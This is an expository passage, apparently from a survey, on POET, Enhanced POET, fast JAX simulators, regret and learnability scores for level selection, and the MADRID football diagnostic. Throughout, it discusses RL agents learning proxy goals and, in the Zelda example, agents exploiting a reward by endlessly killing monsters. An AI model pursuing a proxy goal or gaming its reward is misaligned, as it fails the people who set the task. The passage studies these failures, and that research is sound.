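POET periodically creates new courses. A course can have offspring once its agent earns a return of at least 200, which usually means the robot can reach the end. POET makes up to 512 altered copies of such courses, and each copy inherits its parent's agent. That agent tries the new course, and POET discards the course if the return is below 50 or above 300. This test, called the minimal criterion, removes courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from. Because the lower limit is far below the 230 needed to solve a course, POET accepts courses that no agent can solve yet. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if some existing agent could solve it, so difficulty could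 grow only by drift.

POET then ranks the remaining courses by novelty. If $e$ is the list of a course's feature values, its novelty is the average distance to the five most similar courses, past or present:

$$N(e) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert e - e_j \rVert$$

POET tests agents from the other courses on the most novel new courses and assigns each new course the agent that performs best. A new course joins the population only if it meets the minimal criterion again with that agent. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest courses.

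Meanwhile, every agent trains on its own course. POET uses an algorithm called evolution strategies, which tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored higher. Other reinforcement learning algorithms could replace it.

The last part of the loop is transfer. At regular intervals, POET tests every agent on every other course, both before and after one training step there. If an agent does better than the one currently paired with that course, a copy of it takes over the course. In one run, the agent on the flat course had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but learned to stand up and jump after several hundred rounds. POET then transferred the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training brought its return to 349. The kneeling agent,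 given the same amount of training without transfers, reached 309 and never stood up.

### Courses that direct training could not solve

To check whether POET's courses were hard, Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on some that POET had solved, using the same training algorithm. The best return from five attempts per course was 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. POET's agents scored above 230 on all three.

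A fairer comparison is with a curriculum that builds up to the target course. The agent began on flat ground, and each time its return reached 200, every obstacle feature either stayed the same or moved one mutation step towards its value in the target. The agent received as much training as POET had used on the line of ancestors leading to that course. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard benchmark that was already considered difficult. The curriculum could often solve courses that met one threshold, but it consistently failed to solve those that met two or three.

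Transfer accounts for much of the difference. In three further runs without it, POET solved no course that passed all three thresholds. With transfer, POET made about 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident agent, and about half succeeded.

The targets in these comparisons all came from POET's own successes. The results show that POET solves courses that more direct methods do not, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a designer cannot choose a course in advance and expect POET to solve it. The evidence is also thin because the main experiment consisted of three runs, each of which took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours.

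### Why a frozen robot does not have a proxy goal

The agents trained directly on the hard courses failed by walking up to a difficult obstacle and stopping. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

The reward formula explains this. Suppose a robot has collected 18 points when it reaches a gap, and that clearing the gap would let it finish with 230. If it falls, it ends with 18 − 100 = −82. With a probability $p$ of clearing the gap, jumping beats standing still only if

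$$230p - 82(1-p) > 18, \quad\text{that is, } p > 0.32$$

A robot that has never learned to jump succeeds far less often than that. So small changes that make it jump more often lower its return, and the robot learns to stand still.

A proxy goal earns about as much as the true goal in training. "Don't fall" is therefore not a proxy goal for the frozen robot, which does badly on the course it trains on, and the existing reward function already measures the failure. The robot's regret on the course with wide gaps is at least 230 − 17.9, or about 212. Of the four conditions for exposing and correcting a proxy goal, learning is the one not met here.

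High regret alone is therefore not a sign of a proxy goal. A mouse that runs competently to an empty corner also has high regret, but it needs levels with the cheese somewhere else, while the robot needs easier gaps on which to learn to jump.

POET's courses leave little room for a proxy goal. They reward the robot for moving right, which was the proxy in CoinRun. Every course uses the same reward formula, and no terrain feature can put the goal anywhere else, so the generator does not produce the equivalent of a moved coin. Wang and colleagues describe a separate reward function for each course as a natural extension but left it for later.

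### Terrain drawn by small networks

The five features also limit how long POET can keep producing new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), the second version, replaced them with a compositional pattern-producing network, a small neural network that takes a horizontal position as input and returns the height of the ground there. Running it for every position along the course gives the shape of the whole landscape.

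The first networks are very simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then adjust their weights or add nodes and connections. Each node applies a function, such as a sine or a square, to its input. As the networks grow, the landscapes gain ridges, overlapping waves and fine irregularities. In principle, a large enough network can produce any landscape.

Wang and colleagues introduced a count of novel environments created and solved to measure whether Enhanced POET kept producing new courses. A course adds to the count if it passes the minimal criterion against all the agents from the run so far and some agent eventually solves it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, when the algorithm was running out of new combinations of obstacles. Enhanced POET's count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder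 courses took longer to solve.

Wang and colleagues also tested direct training on 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five runs. Neither of the two learning algorithms they tried could solve the late courses from scratch. A curriculum that raised flat ground into the target landscape in steps of 2% of its height also did significantly worse on those courses than Enhanced POET.

A rising count reveals little about what the agents have learned. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) points out that a process confined to mazes can keep producing new variants that the agent first struggles with and then solves, without any gain in general ability. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) counts a new task only if a language model also classifies it as interesting compared with earlier ones. Neither version of the count would reveal a proxy goal, because agents that only run right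 would solve any number of new CoinRun layouts with the coin at the right-hand end.

### Novelty as a new order among agents

The richer terrain complicated the novelty ranking, because landscapes drawn by networks of different shapes can't be compared in any obvious way. Wang and colleagues solved this by comparing how well the agents perform on each landscape. A course counts as novel if the existing agents' scores on it put them in a new order.

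All current and archived agents first try the course. The program clips their returns between a lower and an upper limit, since an agent that fails completely or succeeds easily has little to learn there. It then replaces the returns with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is again its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

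This invented example has five agents and uses clipping limits of 50 and 300. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Agent | Return on a known course | Rank | Return on a rougher course | Rank | Return on a course with stumps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.5 | 240 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.25 |
| B | 250 | 0.25 | 210 | 0.25 | 80 | −0.25 |
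| C | 210 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| D | 160 | −0.25 | 120 | −0.25 | 20, clipped to 50 | −0.5 |
| E | 90 | −0.5 | 60 | −0.5 | 220 | 0.5 |

The rougher course lowers everyone's return but leaves the order unchanged, so its distance from the known course is 0. The course with stumps moves E from last place to first. Its distance from the known course is

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 0^2 + 0.25^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.17$$

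The largest possible distance with five agents is about 1.58, when the order is completely reversed.

On the original five-feature terrain, POET produced courses as varied and difficult with this measure as with the hand-designed one. The measure requires no knowledge of the domain, but POET needed 82.4% more computation with it. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* for games with two sides, such as cat and mouse, where it helps to choose a varied set of opponents for the next round. Selecting opponents by tournament results, using rankings or a related method, produced better and more varied players than selecting them by behavior.

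### Could a new order reveal a proxy goal?

The following example is an inference from how the measure works, since Wang and colleagues did not study proxy goals. Suppose five agents play CoinRun, with a small bonus for speed. Two of them only run right, and three go for the coin. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, all five collect it, and the two runners come first and second because they are slightly faster. Adding more obstacles may slow everyone down without changing the order. If a mutation moves the coin, the two runners get nothing and tie for last. With tied agents sharing the average of their ranks, this level is at a distance of about 1.38 from the usual ones, more than the course with stumps in the example above. The search would keep it as highly novel without having been given any information about running right.

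This works only if the reward depends on getting the coin, the generator can move the coin, and some agents in the population already pursue the true goal. If all five agents ran to the right, they would get no reward in the new level, just as they would in an impossible one, and the minimal criterion would discard both levels.

Even a mixed population might not be enough, because POET tests each new level on the parent's agent first. If that agent is a runner, it earns nothing, and POET discards the level as too hard before any coin-seeker has tried it. To avoid this, the search would have to apply the minimal criterion to the best return in the population. Transfer also replaces a slower coin-seeker with a faster runner while the coin is at the end, so the true goal could disappear from the population before the first level that distinguishes the two appears. An archive of earlier agents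 gives some protection against this.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) deliberately produces agents with different goals. It does roughly the reverse of POET, keeping the environment fixed and evolving the reward functions, which a language model writes as short programs. Each reward function has its own agent, which is also tested under all the others. A pair survives only if its agent is the best in the population at its own reward and beats random behaviour. In a simulated running robot, this produced agents that gallop backwards, crawl forwards or jump on the spot. Across four environments, the final populations were about 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without central planning. Such a population could provide the disagreement that the ranking measure needs, but it might not include the true goal, or the proxy that an agent in ordinary training would learn.

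If some agent in the population does hold the true goal, its return helps in another way. For agent $i$ in level $\theta$,

$$\max_j V(\pi_j;\theta) - V(\pi_i;\theta) \;\le\; \text{Regret}(\pi_i,\theta)$$

because the best agent in the population can't do better than the best possible policy. The gap between a runner and the best coin-seeker is therefore a safe lower estimate of the runner's regret. In Keys and Chests, the estimate failed because the mouse had only its own luckiest attempt for comparison. A competent rival would have revealed the loss.

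The ranking measure has weaknesses that regret does not. It ignores how much an agent loses, so a tiny difference in speed can change the order as much as a missed coin. It also responds to differences in skill, as with the stumps, so someone would still have to work out whether the losing agents lack an ability or are pursuing something else. Once the archive contains several levels with a moved coin, the next one produces a familiar order and no longer counts as novel, even if the runners still run past the coin. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) makes the related objection that POET's kind of novelty ignores what the agent has already learned from the training levels. A search could use a new order to discover a kind of level, then use regret to decide how long to train on it.

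### From walking to games

Later researchers have changed several parts of POET. According to the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), one extension evolves the robot's body along with its controller and the terrain, and another, LLM-POET, uses a language model to propose new environments. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) arranges terrains in a grid according to their features and searches for a terrain, and a creature that can cross it, to fill each cell. It concludes that both the tasks and the terrain will have to evolve.

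Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, took a step in that direction by applying POET to simple video games. In one of them, modelled on Zelda, the player must take a key to a door while avoiding or killing monsters. Mutations add, remove or move objects on the map. Returns in such games are too sparse for limits like 50 and 300, so the program tests each level with two other players. A level is too easy if a player making random moves can win it, and too hard if a planning program that looks ahead in the game cannot.

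The game rewards the agent for picking up the key, reaching the door and killing monsters, and killing monsters alone can earn more reward than winning. With enough training, agents focused on killing monsters. One took the key, moved a step, killed a monster and then swung its sword forever. This resembles a proxy goal, but it fails the condition on the reward, because the agents were maximising the reward they were given. More levels would not have helped, since agents that hunted monsters would still have scored well in a search guided by this reward.

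Dharna and colleagues then changed the reward so that agents gained reward only by reaching the goal, gained more by reaching it quickly, and were penalised for dying. The share of playable levels that the agents solved rose from 64% to 90% in one run and 83% in another. In a harder version with several doors, it rose from 12.7% to 29%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each setting had only one or two runs, and the 64% figure comes from a shorter run.

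### A population of specialists

POET does not produce the kind of agent that the minimax regret theorem describes. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of an Enhanced POET run on all 80. Each agent had solved its own course, but none could solve all or most of the others. Agents from late in the run often failed even on early, easier courses.

Two agents and two courses are enough to show why this matters. Suppose the best possible return on both courses is 300, and each agent gets 300 on its own course and 0 on the other. Every course then has an agent with no regret, yet each agent has a regret of 300 somewhere. In symbols, POET works towards making the first of these quantities small, while minimax regret concerns the second:

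$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{i}\,\text{Regret}(\pi_i,\theta) \qquad\qquad \min_{i}\,\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}(\pi_i,\theta)$$

A designer could deploy the whole population and pick the right agent for each situation, but that requires recognising the situation, which is hard when an agent has learned a proxy goal. If nobody notices that the coin has moved, an agent that runs to the right looks like a good choice for the level. ACCEL also mutates its levels, but it trains a single agent on all of them, which is why the theorem can apply to it.

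The robots may specialise partly because their networks are small. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) let the agents' networks grow during an Enhanced POET run. Agents with a fixed network of two layers of 40 nodes began to solve new courses more slowly after about 13,000 rounds, while agents with growing networks did not. The best version transferred agents only between populations with similar networks. Its later agents coped much better with unfamiliar courses, and only 10% of 60 courses from the other methods in the comparison remained unsolved. That is a good average, but a worst-case guarantee would also have to cover the unsolved courses. The results come from two runs per method, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

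## Fast JAX simulators and the problem of scoring levels

A single POET run took tens of thousands of processor hours, which put this kind of work out of reach for most research groups. Level search in mazes was slow too, with experiments often taking several weeks (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023, *minimax*). One cause was that the simulator ran on an ordinary processor and the agent's network on a graphics processor (GPU), so observations and actions had to travel between the two throughout training.

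JAX is a library that compiles Python code to run on GPUs and similar accelerators. If researchers write the simulator in JAX, the simulator, the agent and the learning algorithm all run on one chip, which can advance thousands of copies of the environment at once. The minimax library runs both its mazes and its level search this way, and trains over 120 times faster than earlier implementations.

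*JaxUED* (2024) is a similar library, with short implementations that researchers can easily modify. Its search methods matched earlier results, but its domain randomization, which draws levels at random, did much better than earlier papers had reported. Some of the advantage those papers found for search may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

### Survival games, physics puzzles and arcade games

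In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter in JAX. Crafter is a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep. The JAX version ran 257 times faster than the original, and a standard agent reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one GPU. So they built a harder game, Craftax, which has nine floors of caves, dungeons and monsters, and 65 achievements worth 1 to 8 points each. It still runs 169 times faster than the original Crafter. A standard run of a billion steps takes about an hour on a GPU and would take a person more than six years of continuous play. In November 2025, the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025).

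Each Craftax level has new terrain but the same rules and achievements. One rule happens to guard against a proxy goal. The game reshuffles the effects of the coloured potions in every episode, so no colour consistently heals and an agent can't learn to want red potions as a proxy for healing. The designers came up with this rule themselves, without an automated search, to test memory and learning by trial and error.

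*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) offers a much wider variety of tasks. Each level is a two-dimensional scene built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls the motors and thrusters. The agent earns 1 point if the green shape touches the blue shape and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one. Different arrangements of parts can produce a walking robot, a pinball table or a moon lander, all under this same rule.

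During training, the Kinetix physics engine simulated up to 824,000 steps per second, compared with 24,000 for Box2D, the established engine it is based on. With no agent learning, Kinetix was only about 4.5 times as fast, and it was slower than Box2D when fewer than 1,024 copies of the environment ran in parallel. Most of the gain in training therefore comes from running the simulation and the learning on the same chip. Kinetix also runs the same instructions for every scene. This means it must process every possible collision, even though most shapes never touch, but it also lets a search try thousands of very different levels at once, such as a pinball table and a walking robot.

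The level generator adds shapes one at a time and ensures that each level has one green shape, one blue shape and something to control. It discards levels that are solved even if the agent does nothing. It has no practical way to detect unsolvable levels, so many of them remain.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents on generated levels for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 human-designed levels. Without any practice on these levels, the agents solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones, but they improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Training these agents further on a single level usually worked better than training a new agent on it from scratch. On hard versions of two classic tasks, controlling a hopping robot and a walking robot, the pretrained agents learned to complete the level, while agents trained only on that level could not do so consistently.

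In a level called Car-Ramp, a car must back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on Car-Ramp never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never trained on the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little extra training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw this pattern on only 2 of the 74 levels.

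Car-Ramp also shows what a proxy goal could look like in Kinetix. The experiments add a small bonus at each step to speed up learning, $\kappa(d_t - d_{t+1})$, where $d_t$ is the distance between the green and blue shapes and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over $T$ steps add up to $\kappa(d_0 - d_T)$, so a car that drives to the edge of the gap and stops there collects most of the available bonus. "Always move closer" would be a natural proxy for "touch the blue shape", and Car-Ramp distinguishes the two. Nobody has tested whether Kinetix agents learn this proxy.

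In principle, Kinetix comes close to meeting three of the four conditions for exposing proxy goals. The generator can produce all 74 test levels, though most of them would be extremely rare. The main reward follows the same rule in every level. The agent sees the whole scene, so one policy could be optimal in all levels. The fourth condition is that the search finds the right levels.

*OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, October 2025) presents a JAX emulator that runs arcade games on the GPU. It emulates CHIP-8, a very simple virtual machine from the 1970s with 4 kilobytes of memory and a black-and-white 64 × 32-pixel screen. It runs 21 games, including Tetris, Pong and a version of Pac-Man. On a consumer GPU, 8,192 parallel copies of Pong reached 350,000 steps per second, 14 times the speed of a widely used simulator running Atari Pong on the same machine's CPU. However, Octax is more a collection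 of games than a large space of levels. For example, Cavern has seven levels and Space Flight has ten.

The old games have no standard place in memory for the score, so researchers must work out how to compute the reward from each game's memory. In Pong, one register holds both players' scores as the two digits of a single number, and the correct reward is the first digit minus the second. Treating the whole number as the agent's score would give the agent 10 points for each of its own goals and 1 point for each of its opponent's. When Radji and colleagues asked a small language model to work out these rules, it matched their scoring rule in 57% of the games and their rule for when a game ends in only 19%. They had more success with a larger model, which wrote a new shooting game and its scoring rule in three versions of increasing difficulty. Agents scored 10, 9 and 8 on the three versions.

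### Random levels are hard to beat

Fast simulators made it practical to test whether level search works outside small mazes. In Craftax, Matthews and colleagues compared domain randomization with two forms of prioritized level replay and three of ACCEL, which edits stored levels. Only one form of level replay clearly beat random levels. It was the original version, which also learns from new random levels. The worst method was a form of ACCEL that swaps any two tiles on the map. Its agents collected diamonds in over 30% of the levels it replayed, but in only 7% of normal levels. The swaps may simply have made the game easier, for example by moving resources closer to the player. (DiCode, a later system, has a language model write Craftax levels instead.)

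This is partly because nearly every random Craftax level is solvable and useful, so a search has little to improve. Matthews and colleagues also tested their agents on levels from the same generator, which favours agents trained on random levels. Such a test can't reveal much about proxy goals. If levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal are rare in training, they are just as rare in the test, so an agent with the wrong goal can pass.

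In Kinetix, neither level replay nor ACCEL did significantly better than domain randomization, even though so many random levels are useless that a good search should have had plenty to gain. Both methods chose levels using a common estimate of regret, and that estimate was a large part of the problem.

### What the scores measure

The two usual estimates of regret rely on the agent's own predictions. While it learns to act, the agent also trains a value function $V$, which predicts the return it will get from the current situation onwards. The error in this prediction after one step is

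$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward, $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive error means that things went better than expected.

Positive value loss adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights shrink. The score is the average of these totals over the $T$ steps of the attempt, with negative totals counted as zero:

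$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(A_t,\, 0)$$

Maximum Monte Carlo uses $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\bigr)$$

The cheaper score in the mouse mazes was a close relative of this one, with the agent's average return in place of its predictions.

The learnability of a level is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate over several attempts, so computing it requires no predictions. The factor $p$ is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and we ignore discounting, the regret in a solvable level is also $1-p$. Learnability is therefore regret multiplied by the success rate. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

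### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on a simulated wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings only through laser distance readings. The team collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and computed all three scores for each level. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly, but was so noisy that it often favoured levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little to predict its return well, which would make any score based on those predictions unreliable.

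They also looked at the levels each method had stored during training:

| Method | Average success rate in stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Level replay with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Level replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

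A level that the agent solves 97% of the time also has almost no regret, so the older methods were failing at their own task of finding high-regret levels.

The last row is the method that Rutherford and colleagues propose. With the default settings, the agent plays 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, and the method keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels then come from these 1,000, and the rest are new random levels. This requires a lot of extra play, but on a fast simulator playing takes much less time than updating the network.

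Sampling for learnability beat the older methods on the robot task, with one robot and with four, and in a grid world with changing rules. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and the difference appeared only in a harsher test of the agent's worst levels. For this test, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found those on which the agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again to rule out bad luck.

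This test would reveal a proxy goal that an average can hide, but only if the sample contains a distinguishing level. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one.

In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues also tried $1-p$, a score close to true regret, using only levels they knew to be solvable. It did as well as learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the score did badly because it gave those levels the highest priority. So regret itself worked well as a score, as it had in Keys and Chests, where the search succeeded with exact regret and failed with an estimate.

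Selecting levels by learnability also helped in Kinetix. Each round of the search evaluated 12,288 random levels, most of which had low learnability, and kept the 1,024 with the highest learnability. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random levels at all three level sizes. On the large levels, agents trained on random levels did worse than choosing actions at random.

### A level the agent never solves

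None of these experiments tested for proxy goals, and learnability has a blind spot that is particularly serious in such tests. For example, a mouse that should reach the cheese may have learned to go to the corner instead. In one level, the cheese is within reach but far from the corner, and the mouse always fails. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for failing, with no discounting.

The best policy gets 1 and the mouse gets 0, so true regret is 1, the highest possible value. Learnability is 0 × 1 = 0. A regret estimate based on the mouse's best return so far is also 0, because its best and average returns are both 0.

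Now suppose the mouse wanders into the cheese in 5% of attempts. True regret falls slightly, to 0.95. Learnability rises to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The estimate based on the best return stays at 0 until the first success, then jumps to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, assuming the search uses the correct average return. The table adds three levels for comparison.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | Best return so far minus average |
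|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese within reach, mouse always fails | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese within reach, occasional lucky success | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 before the first success, 0.95 after it |
| Cheese within reach, mouse half succeeds | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cheese within reach, mouse nearly always succeeds | 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Cheese walled off | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both practical scores give zero to the level that would correct the mouse, just as they do to an impossible level. This is deliberate, because scoring unsolved levels at zero keeps impossible ones out of training. But it also means that the more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the less useful these scores are for detecting it.

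A 5% success rate helps only a little. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 attempts and doesn't pass 95% until 59. A search that tries each new level ten times would give this one a score of zero about 60% of the time. Even with an accurate success rate, learningability ranks the level no higher than one the mouse solves 95% of the time, although the harder level has 19 times the regret.

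The best-return estimate has one advantage here because it uses the agent's past returns. Suppose the mouse found the cheese once early in training, when it still moved almost at random, and later settled on going to the corner. If the search still has the level and its record, the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1, which is exactly right. Learnability is 0 because it depends only on what the agent does now. Sampling for learnability also replaces its stored levels regularly, so it would soon drop this one.

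With many proxies, an agent pursuing the proxy will sometimes reach the true goal by accident. A mouse heading for the corner will run into cheese that lies near its path, and scoring by learnability will select those levels. Training on them may teach the mouse to go for cheese elsewhere too, but nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the mouse experiments with learnability as the score.

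### Larger mazes and a new estimate

Mead and colleagues criticise the older estimates for a related reason. Positive value loss counts only the times when an agent does better than predicted, but on hard levels agents tend to do worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, measures how far the agent falls short of the prediction.

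Let $Q_m$ be the reward the agent collects in the next $m$ steps plus its discounted prediction for everything after that. The estimate for a stretch of $n$ steps compares the most optimistic of these forecasts with the last one:

$$\hat G^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le m \le n} Q_m - Q_n$$

The reasoning is that if the agent's predictions are correct and the environment is deterministic, the best policy can achieve at least the highest prediction. The full score combines stretches of different lengths and averages over the attempt, but it is zero if the agent has never solved the level.

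This looks promising for proxy goals, at least before the final step. A mouse used to finding cheese in the corner might predict a return of 0.9 as it gets there. If it finds nothing and ends the attempt with 0, the gap is 0.9, close to the true regret of 1, even though the mouse has never solved this level. The rule about unsolved levels then erases this signal. Dropping the rule wouldn't help, because the gap would be just as large in a maze where the cheese is walled off. A short program can tell these two mazes apart by looking for a path, but no practical test of this kind exists for a Kinetix scene.

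Mead and colleagues combined their score with a new level generator, DEGen, which, unlike PAIRED's generator, builds the maze while the agent explores it. The agent sees a square of 5 × 5 tiles in front of it, and whenever this view is about to include tiles that don't exist yet, DEGen generates them. DEGen can therefore receive a reward for each part of the maze, based on what the agent did there, and it doesn't generate parts that the agent never sees.

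They tested this in the mazes with a locked door and a key. The share of hand-designed test mazes that agents solved depended strongly on the size of the training mazes:

| Method, all with the new score | 13 × 13 tiles | 17 × 17 tiles | 21 × 21 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEGen | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| Level replay | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 90% | 57% | 31% |

In the smallest mazes, the choice of score mattered even more than the choice of generator. Agents trained with level replay solved 84% of the test mazes with the new score, 29% with maximum Monte Carlo and 3% with positive value loss. With either of the two older scores, level replay did worse than domain randomization, which doesn't search for levels and reached 52%. Sampling for learnability reached 68%.

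The key mazes resemble the proxy problem in that rare levels require behaviour that the rest do not. But an agent that ignores the key still has the right goal and only lacks a skill. These results are therefore evidence about finding rare levels, and they don't show whether the new score would find levels that expose a wrong goal.

DEGen takes about 26 hours per run, roughly four times as long as the replay methods. It also has to determine which part of the level the agent is about to see, which is easy on a grid and much harder in a three-dimensional game.

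The new score isn't always the best, either. Mead and colleagues also tried Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where most random levels are impossible. ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo did best, with DEGen close behind. Sampling for learnability had some success on only 2 of 20 test puzzles, probably because agents could solve so few random levels that the method had little basis for choosing among them.

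### When more accurate regret makes things worse

A search with a perfect measure of regret can still get stuck, as in the T-mazes, where the agent has to guess which way to turn. Beukman and colleagues ran several experiments to measure the damage. In one, the agent chooses among 64 levers, gaining 1 for the correct lever and losing 1 for any other. The agent can see which lever is correct in some levels but not in others, where both the gain and the loss are ten times as large.

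An agent that guesses gets $(1 - 63)/64 \approx -0.97$ on average when the stakes are low, so its regret is about 1.97. When the answer is hidden, its regret is about 19.7, and training cannot reduce it. A search that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing levels with hidden answers. In the experiment, the resulting agent solved about 1 in 64 of those levels, the best possible rate, but it also failed when the correct lever was visible. With Beukman and colleagues' procedure, which sets such levels aside, the agent always chose the correct lever when it could see the answer.

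The same thing happened with four simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk forward, and in others it had to guess an arbitrary action that it had no way of knowing. Standard regret search trained the robots mainly on the guessing levels. In the walking test, the four-legged robot scored −50 with standard regret search and 257 with the new procedure.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to trigger the problem, and they note that it has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that agents in those benchmarks could often do well in every level at once. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to make training keep returning to the hopeless levels. They expect the problem to matter more as estimates improve and agents observe less of their environments.

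Learnability would avoid the trap in the lever game. When the answer is hidden, the success rate stays at 1/64 and learnability at about 0.015, while levels with a visible answer score much higher as soon as the agent starts to learn them. In a T-maze, however, guessing succeeds half the time, so learnability is 0.25, its highest possible value, even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

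## MADRID: searching a football simulator for an agent's failures

If an agent fails a level every time, we can't tell from its results alone whether the level is impossible. If a different agent succeeds there, the level must be solvable. MADRID (Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity) uses this comparison to search for situations in which an already trained agent plays badly, and does no training itself. The 2024 paper of the same name by Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues applied it to an agent that plays football. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024, put online in December 2025), presents it as a way to examine an agent after training.

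### TiZero and its game

The game is *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), a three-dimensional football simulator built for research. It has eleven players a side and the usual rules, including offside. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and at each step a player chooses one of 19 actions, such as moving in one of eight directions, passing, shooting or sprinting. Outcomes are partly random, so the same shot can score one time and miss the next.

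Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained TiZero, a single network that controls all ten outfield players of a team, while a simple program controls the goalkeeper. Early in training, the ball and the players started close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents were weak. The difficulty rose over ten stages, after which TiZero played against earlier copies of itself. Training took 45 days on 800 processors. TiZero won 85% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%, well ahead of all earlier systems. Its average results therefore gave little reason to look for serious faults.

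### One round of the search

A level in MADRID is a starting arrangement of the ball and the 20 outfield players, specified by 42 coordinates. Play lasts for 128 steps or until a team scores.

MADRID keeps its levels in an archive with one slot for each combination of ball position and reference policy. The pitch has 160 zones for the ball. The reference policies are the players with which the search compares TiZero: 48 snapshots of TiZero from different points in its own training, and the simulator's three programmed opponents (easy, medium and hard). This makes 8,160 slots, each holding at most one level. After filling some slots with random levels, the search repeats four steps:

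1. Pick a stored level together with its reference policy.
2. Shift the ball and the players by small random amounts.
3. Let the reference policy play one team from this start, then let TiZero play the same team, with TiZero as the opponent both times. The difference between the two results is the estimated regret, averaged over four repetitions.
4. Find the slot for the new ball position and the same reference policy. Store the new level there if the slot is empty or the new estimate is higher than the old one.

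This basic scheme is called MAP-Elites. The experiments used a refined version that also adapts its mutations based on what has worked so far. A run of 5,000 rounds took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor. *DreamTest* (2026) aims to reduce this kind of computing time by using a learned world model to predict which levels will make an agent fail, then checking only the most promising ones in the simulator.

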